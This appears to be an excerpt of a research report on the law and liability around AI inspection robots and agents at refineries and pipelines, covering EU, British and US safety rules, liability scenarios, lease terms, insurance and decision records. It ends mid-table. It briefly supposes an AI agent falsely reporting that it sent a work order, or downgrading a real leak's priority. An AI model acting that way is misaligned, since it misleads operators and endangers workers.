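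A robot that only creates work orders can be part of that monitoring. If it replaces manual rounds, the company would need to explain why inspections remain adequate, but it doesn't need to prove that the robot is infallible. If the robot stops the pump, the company also has to account for missed leaks and unnecessary shutdowns. Authorities have to prohibit the use of a site if its measures to prevent or limit major accidents are seriously deficient.

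Great Britain has similar duties under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 2015. HSE enforces them together with the environmental regulators, or with the nuclear regulator at nuclear sites. Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk category, so the pump's industry doesn't exclude it from the rules.

HSE's published position on AI says that existing health and safety law applies whatever technology a company uses. HSE expects companies to assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety, including cyberattacks, and to reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. Companies can choose their methods, but the policy doesn't specify how many leaks a robot has to find. HSE's existing expectations for safety instrumented systems are a much clearer benchmark for a pump shutdown.

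Northern Ireland has its own major-accident regulations, and EU machinery law still applies there. The Northern Ireland Assembly has published an explanatory memorandum on moving AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

### US rules for refineries

The main US rule is the process safety management standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, which OSHA, the federal workplace-safety regulator, issued in 1992. It generally covers processes with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid, or with smaller amounts of many toxic or reactive chemicals. The standard doesn't mention AI.

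The standard requires companies to:

- analyse the hazards of each process and revalidate the analysis at least every five years
- write operating procedures and train the people who use them
- inspect and test important equipment
- control contractors' work and hot work such as welding
- investigate incidents, plan for emergencies and audit compliance every three years

It also requires management of change. The equipment that companies have to maintain includes pumps, emergency shutdown systems, sensors, alarms and interlocks.

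Inspections, including their frequency, have to follow recognised good engineering practice. A company can use a robot to collect evidence, but the record of each inspection has to include "the name of the person who performed the inspection". A technician who examines the robot's pictures could plausibly be named, but there is no plausible name to enter if software files the pictures and nobody looks at them. The cautious approach is to treat robot patrols that nobody reviews as extra monitoring and have a person carry out the required inspections.

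When equipment is outside acceptable limits, the company must correct the problem before further use, or in a safe and timely manner if it takes steps to keep operation safe in the meantime. An AI agent that lowered the priority of a real leak could therefore cause a violation even if it never interacted with the control system.

The standard allows automatic shutdowns, but the company's procedures must state when an emergency shutdown is necessary and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. An AI agent can't take over that responsibility. If the robot's finding can stop the pump, the hazard analysis should cover the consequences of a false alarm, a missed leak and a lost connection.

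#### Protecting people outside the plant

The Environmental Protection Agency's risk management programme, in 40 CFR Part 68, covers many of the same sites but focuses on accidental releases that could harm the public and the environment. Its prevention requirements for refineries closely match OSHA's, so the pump has a similar classification under both.

Companies also have to estimate how far a release could reach. The worst-case estimate can include only passive safeguards, such as a wall around a tank. It can't include a robot that detects a leak and closes a valve, because this safeguard depends on equipment working at the right moment. An estimate for a less severe accident can include active safeguards such as the robot if they would probably survive the event.

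EPA strengthened the programme in 2024 and announced in 2025 that it would reconsider those changes. The older duties to maintain equipment and analyse hazards don't depend on the outcome.

#### Dripping seals and methane leaks

Separate air-pollution rules are more specific about the pump. For many refinery pumps that handle light liquids, EPA requires a visual check for drips every week and an instrument measurement every month. If the seal is dripping, the company has to take an instrument measurement within five days or treat the drip as a leak. After identifying a leak, the company normally has five days to make a first repair attempt and 15 days to finish the repair.

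A robot that passes every eight hours could detect a drip much sooner than a weekly check, but it may not satisfy the monthly requirement. The standard method involves moving a probe around the seal, within about a centimetre of the shaft. A gas sensor on a robot that stops several metres away doesn't do this.

Automatic work orders also need deadlines that match the law. If the template gives every leak "Medium" priority, a crew could arrive too late for the company to meet the five-day deadline for a first repair attempt.

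EPA finalised a separate federal rule for methane in March 2024. It covers oil and gas production, gas processing, and gas transmission and storage, but not refineries. It requires regular leak surveys at many sites, often with gas cameras, and lets companies and technology suppliers apply for approval of alternative detection methods. A survey by a robot with a gas camera doesn't automatically comply, because the rule also sets requirements for how people use the camera.

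In 2025, EPA began reconsidering the methane rule and postponed several deadlines, giving states until January 2027 to submit plans for existing sites. Companies therefore can't assume that the original 2024 timetable still applies. The federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA, withdrew a separate rule on gas-pipeline leaks in January 2025, before its official publication.

### Closing pipeline valves within 30 minutes

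If the pump were at a pipeline pumping station instead of a refinery, PHMSA's rules could apply. For many larger pipelines built or replaced since April 2023, the company has to close the necessary valves as soon as practicable after identifying a rupture, and within 30 minutes. The valves can close automatically or by remote control, so the rule doesn't require human approval.

The 30 minutes begin when the company identifies a rupture, which may be later than the first sign of one. A sudden loss of pressure or a report of a large release counts as notification of a potential rupture, and the company needs procedures to establish quickly whether the rupture is real. A robot's finding could also count as notification, but a small drip from a pump seal wouldn't normally indicate a rupture.

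A slow review queue can therefore delay the response without using up any of the 30 minutes. In the earlier example, the last of 40 simultaneous alerts waited almost two hours. A company that let a possible rupture wait that long would struggle to show that it had identified the rupture as soon as practicable. An alert about a possible rupture should go straight to the control room, where pressure and flow readings can help confirm it.

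### How nuclear regulators grade autonomy

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offers a more useful way to compare systems in its AI strategic plan for 2023–2027. The plan describes these levels of autonomy, here applied to a pump in a nuclear plant:

| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People, without AI | A technician inspects the pump |
| 1: Insight | People, with information from AI | Software marks a possible leak in a picture |
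| 2: Collaboration | People, after AI recommends an action | Software proposes stopping the pump |
| 3: Operation | AI, under human supervision | Software stops the pump while an operator can intervene |
| 4: Fully autonomous | AI, without human intervention | Software stops the pump and manages the response alone |

The NRC calls these levels notional, so they don't amount to a licence for any particular system. It expects systems with less human involvement to need more regulatory scrutiny.

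The level alone isn't enough to judge the risk. Software that recommends a dangerous valve change is only at level 2, yet an operator who accepts the recommendation could cause an accident.

In September 2024, the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It considers both how autonomous the AI is and what could happen if it fails. It sets out principles but creates no new legal requirements.

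This approach would suit refineries better than a list of industries would, because an automatic shutdown would get the same scrutiny whether the pump carried oil, natural gas or hydrogen.

### Which systems fall between the rules?

The clearest gap in the AI Act concerns shutdown systems that refineries or chemical companies build for themselves. Their sites aren't on the list of critical infrastructure. If the software also isn't part of a product that needs outside assessment, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 would apply, even though a mistake could injure people. Major-accident law would still require the company to justify the system, but it has no specific rules on AI oversight.

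The Machinery Regulation covers whether a robot that turns valves can move and work without injuring anyone nearby, but not whether closing a particular valve is safe for the process. The plant's hazard analysis has to cover the process risk, including the possibility that the robot closes a valve the control system can't reopen.

Rules that focus on whether AI can intervene in operations may also miss maintenance agents, because these agents don't control equipment directly. For example, such rules may not cover an agent that postpones the repair of a leaking seal, although OSHA's requirement to correct deficient equipment still applies to the seal.

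The hardest system to classify is one that only creates work orders but has replaced the plant's manual rounds. It resembles the patrol robots that the European Commission treats as lacking a safety function, yet the plant now depends on its findings. None of these regimes sets a minimum detection rate for the robot. An inspector assessing such a system needs to know which manual checks the plant has stopped doing, as well as what the software can switch off.

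## Who is liable when the decision is wrong?

The operating company is most likely to pay, whether its robot misses a leak, raises a false alarm or reports a real leak that nobody repairs. The company normally keeps its safety duties when a machine does the inspection, and one robot maker's published contract shifts much of the remaining loss back to the customer. Suppliers are most exposed when a defect in their product injures someone. The details depend on the country and, in the US, on the state.

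Suppose a refinery leases a robot whose software uses another company's vision-language model, and an integrator connects the robot's findings to the refinery's maintenance software. The table shows what someone would have to prove against each company.

| Defendant | Missed leak burns a worker | False alarm stops the plant | Correct report, no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | In the US, its own employee needs no proof of fault for workers' compensation; others must prove negligence | Nobody to sue: it bears its own loss | It knew or should have known of the leak and failed to act |
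| Robot maker | Its product was defective, or it was careless, and this caused the burn | It broke a promise in the contract | The alert failed to arrive because of its software |
| AI model supplier | Its model was a defective component | Often no contract with the refinery | Rarely any basis for a claim |
| Integrator | Its set-up was careless or defective | It broke the integration contract | Its settings lost, delayed or downgraded the finding |

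### Why the operating company keeps its duties

Safety law places its main duties on the company that employs the workers and runs the plant. That company can pay others to do an inspection, but it generally remains responsible for whether the inspection is adequate. Under the EU's framework directive on workplace safety, 89/391/EEC, an employer that hires outside safety services keeps its own responsibilities.

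British courts have taken a similar view of contractors. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), a contractor's employee was burned in a flash fire while repairing a tank at a chemical plant. The House of Lords upheld the plant company's conviction because the repair was part of how the company ran its business. Inspecting pumps is at least as much a part of running a refinery, whoever owns the robot.

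Blaming the software is unlikely to work either, because the law doesn't treat software as a person who can take over a duty. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected the suggestion that an airline's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answers about refunds, and ordered the airline to pay. The decision doesn't bind other courts and the sum was small, but a refinery that blamed its leak detector would face the same objection.

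These duties don't require the company to guarantee that nobody will be hurt, and many require only what is reasonable or practicable. A refinery that tested the robot on staged leaks and kept its manual rounds until the results were good would have a much better defence than one that stopped the rounds because of a supplier's brochure.

### The robot misses the leak and a fire burns a worker

Suppose a seal drips for two days. The robot passes it six times and reports a clean floor each time. Then the seal fails, and the resulting fire burns a technician.

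In the US, workers' compensation pays an injured employee's medical bills and part of her lost wages, regardless of who was at fault. In return, she usually can't sue her employer for negligence. Most states make an exception if the employer meant to injure her, and some also make one if the employer knew that injury was substantially certain. A leak that nobody knew about wouldn't meet either test. Texas, which has many refineries, lets private employers opt out of the system, but their employees can then sue them for negligence.

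Workers' compensation normally pays nothing for pain and suffering, so the technician has a strong reason to sue a supplier. If she works for a maintenance contractor, she may also be able to sue the refinery, although some states protect the refinery from such suits as if it were her employer. In Great Britain an employee can sue her employer for negligence, while Germany largely replaces such suits with accident insurance.

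#### Proving a case against a supplier

Every detector misses some faults, so a missed leak doesn't by itself prove that the robot was defective. The technician would need to show that the robot fell short of what people could reasonably expect, or that somebody was careless in designing or installing it. Since no supplier has published a detection rate for leaks, she has no obvious standard to compare it with. US courts also disagree about whether software counts as a product, which affects whether she has to prove carelessness.

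She would then have to show that a better robot would probably have prevented the burn. This is plausible in the two-day example, because the robot had six chances to detect the leak and a crew would have had time to replace the seal. But if the leak had started suddenly and caught fire 30 minutes later, even a perfect robot on eight-hour rounds would have had only a 6.25% chance of passing in time. US courts normally require a probability above 50%, so the claim would fail even if the software was seriously defective.

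The integrator is an obvious defendant if it set a waypoint where a pipe hides the seal, or wrote a question that biases the model towards answering "no". The AI model supplier is harder to hold liable. US law generally protects the maker of a sound component unless the maker took a substantial part in integrating that component into a defective product. If a robot misread a gauge, a claimant could point out that Google DeepMind developed gauge reading with Boston Dynamics. Google DeepMind could answer that its model card prohibits safety-critical uses.

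### What changes under the EU's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) would make the technician's claim against the suppliers easier, because she would have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

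Software is a product under the directive, even if it runs in the cloud and customers pay by subscription, but information is not. A supplier might therefore argue that an incorrect answer of "no liquid under pump" is only information. That argument looks weak because the technician's complaint would be about the software that produced the answer.

A court assessing the product has to consider its presentation, its foreseeable use and the other products that people can be expected to connect to it. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, the court also considers whether it failed to do so. The European Parliament and Council give a smoke alarm as an example. A robot sold for detecting dangerous leaks could fit the same description, while one sold for collecting maintenance data fits less well. Warnings give a supplier only limited protection, because they can't make an otherwise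 defective product safe.

#### Updates

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It can't use this defence if the defect came from software or an update within its control. The ability to supply updates counts as control.

Suppose a robot maker's cloud-hosted model recognised a leaking seal in January, and an update in March made it miss the same kind of leak. The maker couldn't defend itself by showing that the January version worked.

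Control over updates can disadvantage plants too. Under its management-of-change procedures, a refinery may keep an old version until it has tested the new one. If the old version misses a leak that the update would have caught, the maker can argue that it did not control installation.

#### Evidence and presumptions

The technician probably has no access to the training data, test results or earlier complaints about the software. Once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including by compiling documents that don't yet exist. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. Defendants can also request evidence from her.

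The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances

If a robot photographs a large pool of fuel and reports a dry floor, the error might count as an obvious malfunction, but missing a thin film of fuel on dark concrete probably wouldn't.

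Another presumption applies if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the technician to prove her case. She then only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of her injury. She can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI model works. The defendant can try to disprove any of these presumptions, for instance with good test results from similar pumps.

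#### Who counts as the manufacturer?

The robot maker is liable for the whole product, including any defective AI model it built in. The model supplier can also be liable, in which case the technician can claim the full amount from either. An integrator can become a manufacturer by developing its own software or by substantially modifying the robot. The refinery's failure to replace a worn seal doesn't reduce what a liable supplier owes the technician, although her own fault can.

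The definition of a manufacturer also includes a company that develops a product for its own use. If a refinery's engineers write their own shutdown software and it injures a neighbour or contractor, the refinery could therefore be liable as the software's manufacturer. The AI Act's high-risk rules may not cover that software. If they don't, the directive would partly fill the gap, but only after someone has been hurt.

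#### What the directive doesn't pay for

Only people can claim, not companies. They can claim for death, injury and damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes. The technician can claim for her burns, and a neighbour for a damaged house. The refinery can't claim for its burned pump or lost production, so it has to rely on its contracts and national law.

An insurer that has compensated the technician can take over her claim if national law or a contract allows it. A robot maker could therefore face a claim from a large insurer with its own experts, even if the technician never sues herself.

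### Old robots, late laws and unfinished bills

A robot placed on the EU market before the changeover stays under the 1985 rules. In *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), DLA Piper expects the two regimes to coexist for about ten years. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules. The directive's text supports this for substantial modifications, such as an update that gives the robot a new purpose and creates a new hazard, but not for a small bug fix.

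EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many are behind. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in early November, counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Twelve countries had started, and 13 had reported no significant progress. It didn't list Germany as finished, although Germany had published its law on 27 October. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline. Until a country passes its law, claimants there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

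National laws also differ, even though the directive is meant to produce the same rules. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the test for difficult cases, which helps claimants. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can order disclosure from third parties such as software suppliers. If the technician sued only the robot maker in Germany, the court could also order the AI model supplier to disclose its test results. A third party that refuses may face penalties, but its refusal doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective.

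The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove against companies that supply or use AI, which could have included the refinery. The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). A claim that the refinery was careless therefore still depends on national law.

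Great Britain is keeping its older product-liability rules for now. Its Law Commission proposed on 8 October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products. A final report is expected in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Northern Ireland has to implement the EU directive, but Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress there as of September.

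The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI. It covers both developers and deployers, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, so it could apply to a refinery as well as its suppliers. Durbin and Hawley's summary of their bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines AI systems to include software that makes or facilitates decisions. That seems to cover both the leak detector and an AI agent that assigns repairs.

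Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue under the bill. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* adds that they would have four years to sue, and that the bill would apply to harm from before it became law. It would also restrict unconscionable liability waivers. But at the end of August 2026, PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed the bill as only introduced.

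A competing Senate bill, the RISE Act of June 2025, would give AI developers conditional immunity when licensed professionals, such as engineers, use their AI at work, provided the developers have published certain information about it. This would leave more of the responsibility with the engineer who relied on a finding. The immunity probably wouldn't apply if the user were a maintenance planner without a licence.

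### A false alarm shuts the plant

Suppose the software misclassifies a reflection as a pool of fuel and the decision system stops the plant. Nobody is hurt, but the refinery loses $2 million in production.

The EU directive doesn't help the refinery, because companies can't claim under it. US law has much the same effect. Under the economic loss rule, a business that has lost only money because a product didn't perform as expected usually has to sue for breach of contract rather than under product-liability law. The refinery therefore needs to show that its supplier broke a contractual promise.

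The AI model supplier may have a contract only with the robot maker. The refinery often has a stronger claim against the integrator, which may have agreed to specific tests or a maximum number of false alarms. If the contract sets no such limit, the refinery would have to argue that the integrator failed to take reasonable care. That would be difficult if the refinery had asked for shutdowns without review.

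#### What one robot lease promises

Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025) shows how much liability a standard contract can leave with the customer. Other suppliers' terms may differ, and a large refinery may be able to negotiate.

| Term in the lease | What it means for the refinery |
|---|---|
| Customers should independently verify the AI inspection software's output before making decisions based on it | A claim over an unreviewed shutdown starts badly |
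| The maker promises no substantial defects in material or workmanship, and offers repair or replacement | There is no promised detection or false-alarm rate |
| Neither side pays for indirect or consequential losses | Lost production may be excluded entirely |
| The maker's total liability is capped at the customer's last 12 months of payments | Even a successful claim may recover little |
| The customer must have liability and property insurance | The refinery needs cover for injuries linked to the robot's use |

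If the refinery had paid a hypothetical $150,000 over the past year, it could recover at most 7.5% of its $2 million loss. It might recover nothing, because a court could treat all the lost production as consequential. The cap doesn't apply to breaches of the lease's sections on reverse engineering, prohibited uses and the software licence, but these are mostly the customer's obligations.

Orbit's automatic work orders can conflict with the verification clause because they go out before anyone has seen the picture. Counting the crew's visit as the verification resolves this and is reasonable for a $500 inspection, but it doesn't work if a finding directly triggers a shutdown or cancels other work.

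Under Boston Dynamics' *Orbit Terms and Conditions of Subscription* (2025), customers using the cloud version of Orbit receive a credit of 10% of the quarterly fee if the service is available less than 99% of the time, and 20% if availability falls below 95%. In a 90-day quarter, the service could be down for 21.6 hours before any credit is due. These credits are the only remedy under the uptime agreement, which excludes beta products and scheduled maintenance. A plant that relies on Orbit for urgent alerts needs another way to receive them.

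#### Indemnities can send an injury claim back

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. Boston Dynamics promises to cover claims by injured third parties only to the extent that a defect in its product was the exclusive cause of the injury. A burn from a leaking pump almost always has another cause, the worn seal. The payment cap applies to this indemnity too.

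In return, the customer gives a broader promise, which covers other claims over injuries caused by the customer's use of the robot, except to the extent that they arise from Boston Dynamics' negligence or misconduct. The lease sets no matching cap on what the customer pays. The refinery could still argue that the pump, not its use of the robot, caused the burn.

Suppose workers' compensation law bars the technician from suing the refinery, so she sues the robot maker and wins. If the refinery's promise to indemnify the maker applies, the refinery could have to pay the claim that the law protected it from. States differ on when they enforce such promises by employers.

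The EU directive wouldn't necessarily prevent this either. It stops a supplier from using a contract to limit what it owes the injured person, but it generally lets companies divide the cost between themselves afterwards.

#### Would insurance pay?

Property insurance often includes business-interruption cover, but standard policies require physical damage. They would normally cover a shutdown caused by an explosion but might not cover one caused by a false alarm at an undamaged plant.

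Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from some liability policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions can apply to systems that learn from data and create content or responses. That could include a vision-language model that writes "no liquid under pump", but not a fixed temperature limit. Some insurers have drafted broader exclusions for almost any use of AI, mainly for policies that cover professional mistakes or claims against directors.

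It is unclear how such an exclusion would apply to a missed leak. A refinery fire is an ordinary insured event, and the robot only failed to prevent it. But if the policy excludes injuries "arising out of" AI, the insurer could argue that the failed inspection was part of the cause. In that case, replacing manual rounds with a robot could weaken the refinery's cover without changing the hazard. Weaker cover would also make the lease's insurance requirement harder to meet. The refinery should ask its insurer for a written answer before it stops the rounds.

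### The robot reports the leak and nobody acts

In the third version, the robot correctly reports liquid under the pump on Monday, but the finding stays in a queue and the seal fails on Thursday. The robot maker has a good defence, because its product worked as intended. The question is then whether the refinery, or anyone whose software lost or delayed the finding, is liable.

If the integrator's template gave every leak "Medium" priority, for example, a claimant could call this careless. The integrator might answer that the refinery approved the template. An AI agent's false report that it had sent a work order would be a clearer defect.

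#### When does a stored finding count as knowledge?

US law generally treats what a supervisor learns at work as the company's knowledge. Software isn't an employee, so a company probably doesn't actually know about a finding nobody has opened. But under negligence law, what a company should have known also matters, and a company that sends a robot to look for leaks in its refinery can hardly claim it had no reason to read the results.

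| What happened to the finding | Did the company know? |
|---|---|
| A supervisor opened it | Yes, in almost every case |
| An alert waited unread for three days | Probably should have known |
| An alert arrived five minutes before the fire | Probably not in time to act |
| Software stored the finding but sent no alert | Depends on whether a careful company would have checked |
| A picture showed the leak but the software flagged nothing | Much harder to prove |

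In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side knew of the mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. A court that took the same approach to the refinery might ask what the person who set up the queue knew about its delays.

#### OSHA's version of the question

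When OSHA accuses an employer of breaking a safety standard, it has to show that:

- the standard applied
- the employer didn't comply with it
- employees had access to the hazard
- the employer knew of the condition, or could have known with reasonable diligence

The last element concerns knowledge of the leak, so it doesn't matter whether the planner had heard of the rule on deficient equipment. A finding from Monday is strong evidence that the refinery could have known about the leak by Thursday. The refinery can't rebut that evidence just by showing that nobody opened the queue, because a diligent employer would have had someone check it.

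A violation is wilful only if the employer intentionally disregards the law or is plainly indifferent to safety. One overlooked alert probably doesn't prove either. It would be different if managers had received repeated warnings about a growing backlog of hydrocarbon leaks and decided not to address it. In 2025 the maximum penalty was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful one. A wilful violation that kills an employee can also be a crime.

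Ignoring a known leak may also affect workers' compensation by bringing the case closer to the exception some states make for employers who know that injury is substantially certain. That test is demanding, and knowing that a seal might fail usually isn't enough to meet it.

#### "Most of the alerts were false"

The refinery could plausibly argue that frequent false alerts explain a slow response. In the earlier example, ten robots produced 210 alerts a day, and only 4.5% were real. A planner who has found nothing under the last 20 pumps might not rush to the next one.

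A well-known American test for negligence, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. The earlier cost rule uses nearly the same comparison, and under it a 4.5% chance of a real fault easily justified a $500 inspection. On those numbers, failing to inspect was unreasonable, even though the alert was probably false. Judges and juries rarely do the calculation explicitly, but a claimant's lawyer could. The refinery also chose how many robots to use, where to set the alert limits and how many planners to employ, so it would struggle to argue that the backlog was outside its control.

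"Could have known" covers information that a company chose not to collect or read, so a company that stores fewer findings to limit the evidence against it may still be liable. Deleting records could also hurt its defence. Sending fewer, better alerts and giving each one an owner and a deadline would reduce both the legal risk and the risk of fire.

### Will the nearest person get the blame?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. The name refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, summarises the idea as a human absorbing the blame and so protecting the system. Elish developed it from cases such as the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

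The maintenance planner is an obvious person to hold liable, because an investigator will find her name beside the alert she dismissed. But she may have had only about two minutes for each alert, and she couldn't see the leaks that the software didn't flag. If the contract requires independent verification, it is easier to describe the accident as her mistake, even if nobody gave her enough time to verify anything.

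Elish studied well-known accidents and their media coverage, which can show how blame shifts but not how often. Investigations can also shift blame away from operators. After the explosion at Milford Haven, HSE criticised the displays, the alarms and management decisions instead of blaming only the operators.

Another objection is that the person blamed for a mistake may not be the one who pays for it. A planner who makes a careless mistake at work rarely pays the damages, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence. She could still lose her job or, in serious cases, face prosecution. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

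That case also shows why human responsibility can't simply be removed, because the driver failed to do an assigned job. A planner who approves alerts without opening them is also partly at fault if she had time to open them. Planted test cases and workload records would help distinguish her from a colleague who looked carefully and still missed the leak.

Courts can also divide responsibility between the maker of an automated system and an inattentive user. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal crash in which he had been using Tesla's Autopilot system and had dropped his phone.

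It is unclear whether any court has decided a case in which an inspection robot's finding led a plant to make the wrong decision. The law firms' accounts of the EU directive don't cite one, but those rules are too new to have produced judgments. Companies may also settle or go to private arbitration, and a workers' compensation claim can end without anyone examining the software. The closest comparisons in this report are the decisions on chatbots, trading software and cars, but none involved a company that already had separate legal duties to inspect the equipment that failed.

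## What record is needed to reconstruct a decision?

To explain a wrong decision, an investigator needs the robot's original sensor data, the exact software that analysed them, the rules that turned the finding into an action, and the names of the people who could have stepped in. A work order contains very little of this. The plant has to set up a fuller record in advance, because nobody can recover most of these items after an accident.

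### A record for the leaking pump

Suppose the robot reports liquid under the pump at 3:05 on Tuesday morning. The decision system waits fifteen minutes for an objection and then issues an urgent work order. A few hours later a planner lowers its priority, and on Thursday the seal fails and the leak catches fire. The table shows an invented record of this decision.

| Field | Entry for the pump | Question it answers |
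|---|---|---|
| Visit | Pump P-204, Tuesday 03:04:10; robot's clock 0.2 seconds slow | Which pump was it, and how does the time line up with other logs? |
| Position | 2.1 metres from the seal, camera 3 degrees off its planned angle | Could the camera see the seal? |
| Raw data | Original photograph, thermal image, sound and gas reading | What did the sensors measure? |
| Sensor health | All sensors running; gas sensor last tested on 1 March | Does a gas reading of zero mean clean air or a dead sensor? |
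| Software | Name and version of the AI model, with its settings | Which program produced the finding? |
| Instructions and limits | "Is there liquid under this pump?"; alert if the score is above 0.70 | What did the plant ask, and what counted as a fault? |
| Finding | "Liquid under pump", score 0.81, severity 4 | What did the software conclude, and how confidently? |
| Action chosen | Rule 12: urgent work order after a 15-minute veto period | Why did this finding lead to this action? |
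| People | Planner on call notified at 03:05; message unopened at 03:20 | Who could have stopped it? |
| Result | Maintenance software confirmed the order at 03:20 | Did the action really happen? |
| Overrides | 07:42: planner changed "urgent" to "medium", reason "old stain"; 37 alerts waiting | Who changed the decision, and under what conditions? |

The record shows that the software was not at fault, since it found the leak and issued the order on time. It also gives the number of waiting alerts. Without that number, an investigator would see that the planner made the wrong decision but not the workload she faced when she made it.

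The work order alone might show "Inspect seal, medium priority" and the time. "Medium" could have come from the planner, from the AI model's grading or from a template like the one in Boston Dynamics' example, which gave a severity-4 leak medium priority by default. If the priority was wrong, the fix depends on which of these set it.

If the robot misses the leak, there is no work order, so the plant needs a record of every visit, including those that produced no finding. The score is especially useful for explaining a missed leak. A score of 0.68 would mean that the plant's limit of 0.70 narrowly excluded a real leak, while 0.05 would mean that the model didn't recognise it.

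Storage limits don't justify deleting these records. A robot that makes 180 inspections a day, at 5 megabytes each, produces about 165 gigabytes in six months, which fits on an inexpensive drive.

### Running the old model again

An investigator may want to run the stored photograph through the same model to see whether it repeats the mistake, but if the model was part of a cloud service, it may no longer exist. AIVI-Learning switched to Gemini in April 2026, so anyone investigating an earlier finding would need Boston Dynamics to have kept the old model. Running the photograph through the new model would only show how the new model behaves. A court can order a supplier to disclose evidence, but this doesn't help if the supplier has deleted the old model.

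Even the model version that gave the original answer may answer differently when rerun because of its built-in randomness, so repeated runs are more informative than one. If it answers "no liquid" in 97 of 100 runs, it consistently fails on this picture. If it does so in 55, it could almost as easily have given a different answer the first time.

The photograph in the record also has to be the original file. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a control experiment in which researchers passed 500 pictures through an AI image editor with instructions to change nothing. One model's preferred answer still changed for 3.6% of the pictures when it answered immediately, and for 8% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Ordinary image compression probably has a smaller effect, but the plant can rule it out by keeping the originals.

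AIVI-Learning customers have to share their data with Boston Dynamics, so the company may hold copies of the pictures. Its announcement includes no storage period and no offer of access for investigations. A plant should keep its own copies and negotiate how long the supplier will keep retired models, or at least how long it will run old pictures through them. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that cloud contracts cover audits and incident response.

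### The ethical black box

Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed an equivalent for robots that would continuously record sensor data and the robot's internal status. They argued that investigators need such a record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and so establish who is responsible.

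After this proposal, researchers in the RoboTIPS project built and tested several trial versions, including one each for the e-puck and MIRO robots, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) then published the specification in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. The specification covers robots that interact with people, such as care robots.

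In this design, data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot. One record identifies the robot and the person responsible for it. The others contain time-stamped operating data, typically saved every two seconds for motors and every ten seconds for camera images. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest data. At the image size and rate in the team's example, a 32-gigabyte card would hold about 12 days of pictures, too short a period for investigating a bearing that warmed up over several months.

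The draft would need additions for plant inspections. It makes recording the robot's decisions and the reasons for them optional, and it has no set field for the AI model's version, the alert limits, the confidence score or the robot's position. Manufacturers can add their own fields, but two manufacturers could then record the same item in incompatible ways. The recorder also covers only the robot, while the choice to log a leak or send a crew is made in other software.

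The records are also vulnerable to tampering. Each one ends with a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, but the draft specifies a type meant to reveal accidental damage, so someone who alters a record can calculate a new code to match. A plant could instead link the records by including in each one a cryptographic code calculated from the one before, and regularly send the latest code to an outside party. Changing an old record would then break the link to every later one.

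In the team's sample log, a "Halt" command and a later "Run" command have the same timestamp, probably because someone copied a line. In a real investigation, an error like this could make it hard to tell whether an operator tried to stop the robot before or after an accident.

### IEEE 7001

The engineering association IEEE has published a broader standard, IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who helped write it, describe the draft in *IEEE P7001*. It defines separate levels of transparency for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. These are the draft's levels for investigators, in shortened form:

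| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide | For the leaking pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Only witnesses and the work order |
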